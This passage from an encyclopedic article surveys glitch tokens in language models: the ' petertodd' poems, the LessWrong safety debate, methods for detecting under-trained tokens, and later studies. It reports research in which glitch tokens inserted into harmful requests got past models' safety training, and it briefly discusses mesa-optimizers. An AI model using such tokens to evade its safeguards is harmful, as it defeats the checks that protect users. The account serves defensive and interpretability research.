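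A request for a poem about " petertodd" usually got a poem about something else. In 2,000 attempts with text-davinci-003, 1,042 poems mentioned " Leilan" and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". Shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models, Watkins repeated the test with 4,608 wordings, varying the tone and the kind of text requested. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" were still the most likely substitutes, with average probabilities of about 22% each, so the pattern didn't depend on a single prompt.

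Models portrayed " Leilan" as a goddess, often a Mesopotamian one, although the character in the game is a fire dragon. Watkins found a plausible ordinary explanation in Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria. Texts about the site would have put the token near the names of goddesses such as Ishtar. In 2024 Watkins also proposed that GPT-3 had learned two archetypes, a destructive trickster and a great mother, and that the two barely trained tokens happened to point towards them. Watkins calls this hypothesis "admittedly vague".

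There are good reasons to doubt it. Watkins reported that GPT-J, which has the same tokens, did not seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd". In the comments on the second post by Rumbelow and Watkins, a participant observed that "attRot", an obscure variable from Kerbal Space Program, also produced deities and mythology, so mythical themes weren't unique to this pair. Some of the most dramatic passages also came from prompts that had already introduced " petertodd" as a deity or a "linguistic entity". One commenter suggested a simpler explanation: the token's embedding happened to resemble the difference between "antagonist" and "protagonist". Testing that directly would require GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI never released.

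Many readers preferred to treat a token as a character. One claimed to know "exactly who" " petertodd" was, and compared it to an inner oppressor familiar from therapy. Another questioned it by name and reported cryptic replies in an "obscure Dravidian script", but someone pointed out that one of the replies was in Thai. A blogger who interviewed Watkins in 2024 called the glitches "windows into a mind that we do not yet understand". In that interview, Watkins compared asking a model for poems to giving a traumatised child felt-tip pens. A more sceptical commenter was wary of reading too much into "these tarot cards" and suspected that the models were producing more or less random text.

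Bokar N'Diaye's conference abstract *It Writes Scared* (2026) examines this split sociologically. N'Diaye contrasts interpretability researchers, who suspected a fluke in the embeddings, with self-described "cyborgists", who were open to dialogue with entities inside the model. When ChatGPT's odd replies stopped, some members called the change a "lobotomy" and wrote that the model now "writes scared". N'Diaye argues that such language helped them reclaim authority over a product that they could access only through OpenAI. But N'Diaye assumes that OpenAI had silently patched the behaviour, which Watkins came to doubt.

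## Safety debate, later research and Rumbelow's company, 2023 to 2026

Many AI safety researchers took the finding as a warning about testing. OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions and released ChatGPT to a huge public, but it had apparently not noticed that a harmless username could make the models malfunction. So good behaviour on ordinary inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on unusual ones, a point Rumbelow also made to Vice. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, and on how closely it resembles failures that would do real harm.

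### The argument and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, commented under the original post, "I strongly approve of this work." He added that he had not checked the work thoroughly or compared it with the rest of the field. He liked that the pair had used technical tools to find anomalies inside a model, matched these to odd observable behaviour, and followed up. He saw in this at least the beginnings of a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system will break instead of imagining how it will work. He wanted the field to cherish people who find "interesting new kinds of AI breakages".

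Yudkowsky was praising a way of working and did not claim that glitch tokens were dangerous in themselves. One reader was baffled that the post had become the tenth-highest-rated in LessWrong's history. A participant in the same discussion took Yudkowsky to mean that people should do much more work of this sort, not that this example was especially impressive.

Another reader asked whether it would be wiser to keep such failures private until OpenAI declared a model safe, because a failure the company didn't know about would properly test that claim, while OpenAI could simply patch a published one. Someone replied that the models were already public, so publishing ways to break them did little harm.

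LessWrong also holds an annual review of older posts, and this one became eligible at the end of 2024. The cause was well understood by then, but one reviewer argued that the finding still mattered because people who chat with a model easily start to think of it as human-like, and glitch tokens break that impression. A person shown an unfamiliar symbol would not reply, as a model did to a glitch token, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. The reviewer admitted that the comparison might be unfair, since a person can break a symbol down into lines and shapes, while a model cannot break down a token.

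The reviewer then connected the tokens to mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that pursue their own goal, possibly different from the one their developers trained them for. To people who dismiss that idea as science fiction, the reviewer answered that glitch tokens sounded like science fiction too, and seem unsurprising now only because of hindsight.

The analogy is loose. A glitch token is an input with no learned meaning, and the resulting output is mostly disorderly. A mesa-optimizer would have to pursue the wrong goal competently, on inputs it processes normally. The tokens therefore do little to show that mesa-optimizers are likely, but they are a good reply to someone who rejects a possible failure just because it sounds too strange.

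Sceptical commenters thought the findings mundane. One didn't "understand the fuss" and suspected an uninteresting effect that specialists might already understand. This commenter suggested hubness, which probably explains how the pair came across the tokens but not the replies. Another was enthusiastic about the search method but, to stop a model from saying offensive things in a real product, would rather start with prompts that users might realistically type and leave "crazy edge cases like 'StreamerBot'" for later.

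The sceptics were right that the cause is mundane, but that doesn't mean the failure was easy to foresee. The older LessWrong post on GPT-2's embeddings had suggested the right cause, yet its writer had not discovered the behaviour. The explanation did provide a way to look for the same fault in other models.

### Finding the tokens from a model's weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had needed thousands of prompts and a fair amount of personal judgement to produce their list. Land and Bartolo wanted an automatic method for any model whose weights are public. They first excluded tokens that stand for only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. To find the second kind, they turned each token into text, tokenized that text, and checked whether the same token came back. They then ranked the remaining tokens by signs of under-training in the weights and prompted the model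 with the most suspicious 2%.

The sign Land and Bartolo used depends on how the model stores its embeddings. If it has separate tables for reading tokens and for scoring them as outputs, they look at the length of each input embedding. Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. The embeddings of tokens that occur in the training text also receive adjustments that counteract the shrinking, but the embedding of a token that never occurs drifts towards zero.

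If the model has a single shared table, they rely on the output side. The downward push on the scores of never-used tokens leaves their embeddings pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and call the result u. For any other token with embedding e, they calculate the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

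The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so tokens with small distances are suspected glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had looked for tokens close to the centroid, a method that failed in GPT-2 XL. The distance measure has a rationale and does not require the tokens to be near the centroid.

Land and Bartolo ran their prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo, to see how much the 2% cut-off missed. Of the 49,575 tokens tested, 191 failed, and a developer who tested only the 2% ranked most likely to be under-trained would have found more than 90% of them.

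Across the models they examined, severely under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 7B had only 20. Its successor, Llama 3 8B, which added 28,000 tokens to GPT-4's vocabulary, had 556. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B extended the same vocabulary further and had 2,450. Factors other than vocabulary also matter, since Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and the larger Gemma 7B, with an identical vocabulary, had 800.

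Land and Bartolo could trace some of StarCoder2's tokens to their exact source because its developers had published the tokenizer's training data. Several long tokens came from a single document that demonstrated long variable names in Java by running Latin filler text together. Some Swiss German tokens came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. If one document can create a token, it is less surprising that a forum with hundreds of thousands of posts did so.

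Land and Bartolo could not inspect closed models, so they tested them with tokens that were likely to be under-trained. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Claude 2.1 failed on some, but none of the same strings caused failures in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer. Google's Gemma team fixed a tokenizer fault that Land and Bartolo had reported. The two researchers advise developers to check for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before paying for the full training.

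### GlitchHunter and GlitchMiner

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked for glitch tokens by testing models' behaviour instead of examining their weights. They asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. If a model failed any of the three tasks, they classed the token as a glitch token. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in the models' three tokenizers.

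Testing every token took more than a week, so Li and colleagues built a faster tool called GlitchHunter. It links each token to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, divides the network into clusters, and tests the clusters for failures. It then repeats the process on the clusters that contain failures until nothing changes. GlitchHunter needed about 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens. It relies on the same clustering that led Rumbelow and Watkins to the strings.

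Many of the 7,895 glitch tokens are probably fragments or punctuation that models handle clumsily, with little in common with " SolidGoldMagikarp". The listed examples include GPT-3.5 misspelling "hierarchy" and GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, which is arguably not a malfunction. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in popular collections of instructions and chats, and tokens that common are unlikely to be under-trained. They also report getting the crudest of the 2023 insults from text-davinci-003, a later model than davinci-instruct-beta, with a string of question marks.

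In February 2023 a commenter on the original post had wished for something like fuzzing, in which a computer hunts automatically for inputs that break a program. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, came close to this. They look for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to output when it should repeat them. Their measure is entropy, where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token:

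H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. GlitchMiner starts from one token and uses the gradient, which shows how entropy changes as the embedding moves, to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. GlitchMiner is related to Rumbelow and Watkins's original search method, but it looks for glitch tokens on purpose.

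Wu and colleagues tested GlitchMiner on ten models from five families. On average, 612 of its first 1,000 candidates were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found. They counted a token as a glitch only if the model failed to repeat it under three different wordings.

However, a search for uncertainty could miss mistakes that a model makes confidently. In janus's comparison of models, text-davinci-003 put almost all its probability on the start of "distribute", so the entropy of its output was very low.

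### Glitch tokens in current models

The LessWrong reviewer believed that newer models had mostly or entirely lost the behaviour. That is true of the famous strings in ChatGPT but not of glitch tokens in general. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested the entire vocabularies of ten open-weight models, some of them released in 2026, and found failures in all ten. They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues. Five of the models show the range:

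| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens it failed to repeat | Tokens that failed any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, and Tang and colleagues count 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap probably comes from the tests, so the percentages above do not mean that the problem has grown tenfold since 2024. Land and Bartolo left out fragments of characters and counted a token only if the model almost never produced it under any of their prompts. Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model copied it inexactly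 once.

Tang and colleagues' repair method, GlitchPatch, leaves the model unchanged and replaces a faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. With "fortawesome" as a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When GlitchPatch split the string, the model gave a relevant answer about an icon library. The method fixed 85% of the failures across the ten models. Because the text and the model stayed the same, the fault must have lain in how the model represented the token. The choice of split also matters, since undoing only the last merge that created the token fixed only about 40% of failures in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

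The failures also matter outside artificial tests. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and gave the models three everyday tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly, and completing a name in program code. The models failed at least one task for 71% of the tokens. Tang and colleagues also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these requests, and to 6.1% once GlitchPatch had re-split the tokens. Most of the same group had already shown that glitch tokens can get past safety training. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, reported the problem to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

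This weakens the complaint that nobody would type such strings. Ordinary users rarely will, but an attacker can enter one deliberately, and a program that passes product names or code to a model may include one by accident.

The evidence for closed models is patchier. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" in September 2025, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". OpenAI had by then released GPT-oss, an open-weight model with the same vocabulary, so outsiders could look for suspicious tokens there and try them on GPT-5. Many of the strangest tokens were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Their embeddings were unusually large and far from the average, the reverse of what Rumbelow and Watkins had seen in GPT-J. GPT-5 could translate some of these phrases, which suggests they appeared in its training data at least occasionally.

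Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but on weaker evidence. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. For Opus 5, they cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), which found that a short phrase of ordinary words could make the model write as if it were continuing the user's message.

That case is a poor example of a glitch token, but it illustrates the safety argument well. A check for under-trained tokens would not have caught it, because the model had enough training on all the words. Problems in a vocabulary can also come from text that was too common in training, rather than too rare. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes clusters of ethically troubling words in Qwen2.5-1.5B to such text. Understanding " SolidGoldMagikarp" has made one class of failure predictable but has not identified the others, so developers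 still have reason to test models on strange inputs.

### Rumbelow's grant and company

In April 2023, two months after the original post, Rumbelow received a $195,000 grant. The grant's listing mentions the attention the findings had drawn. Rumbelow also founded Leap Labs, which began with interpretability and has said the glitch token work sparked wide interest.

The publicity was evidently useful as a credential, but a mention in a listing does not show that the money depended on it, and a company has reason to stress the interest in its founder's research. The subject matter is a more direct connection, since Leap Labs continued the interpretability work that had turned up the tokens. Watkins kept studying the tokens themselves.

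Leap Labs later turned to scientific discovery, which took it further from the behaviour of chatbots.
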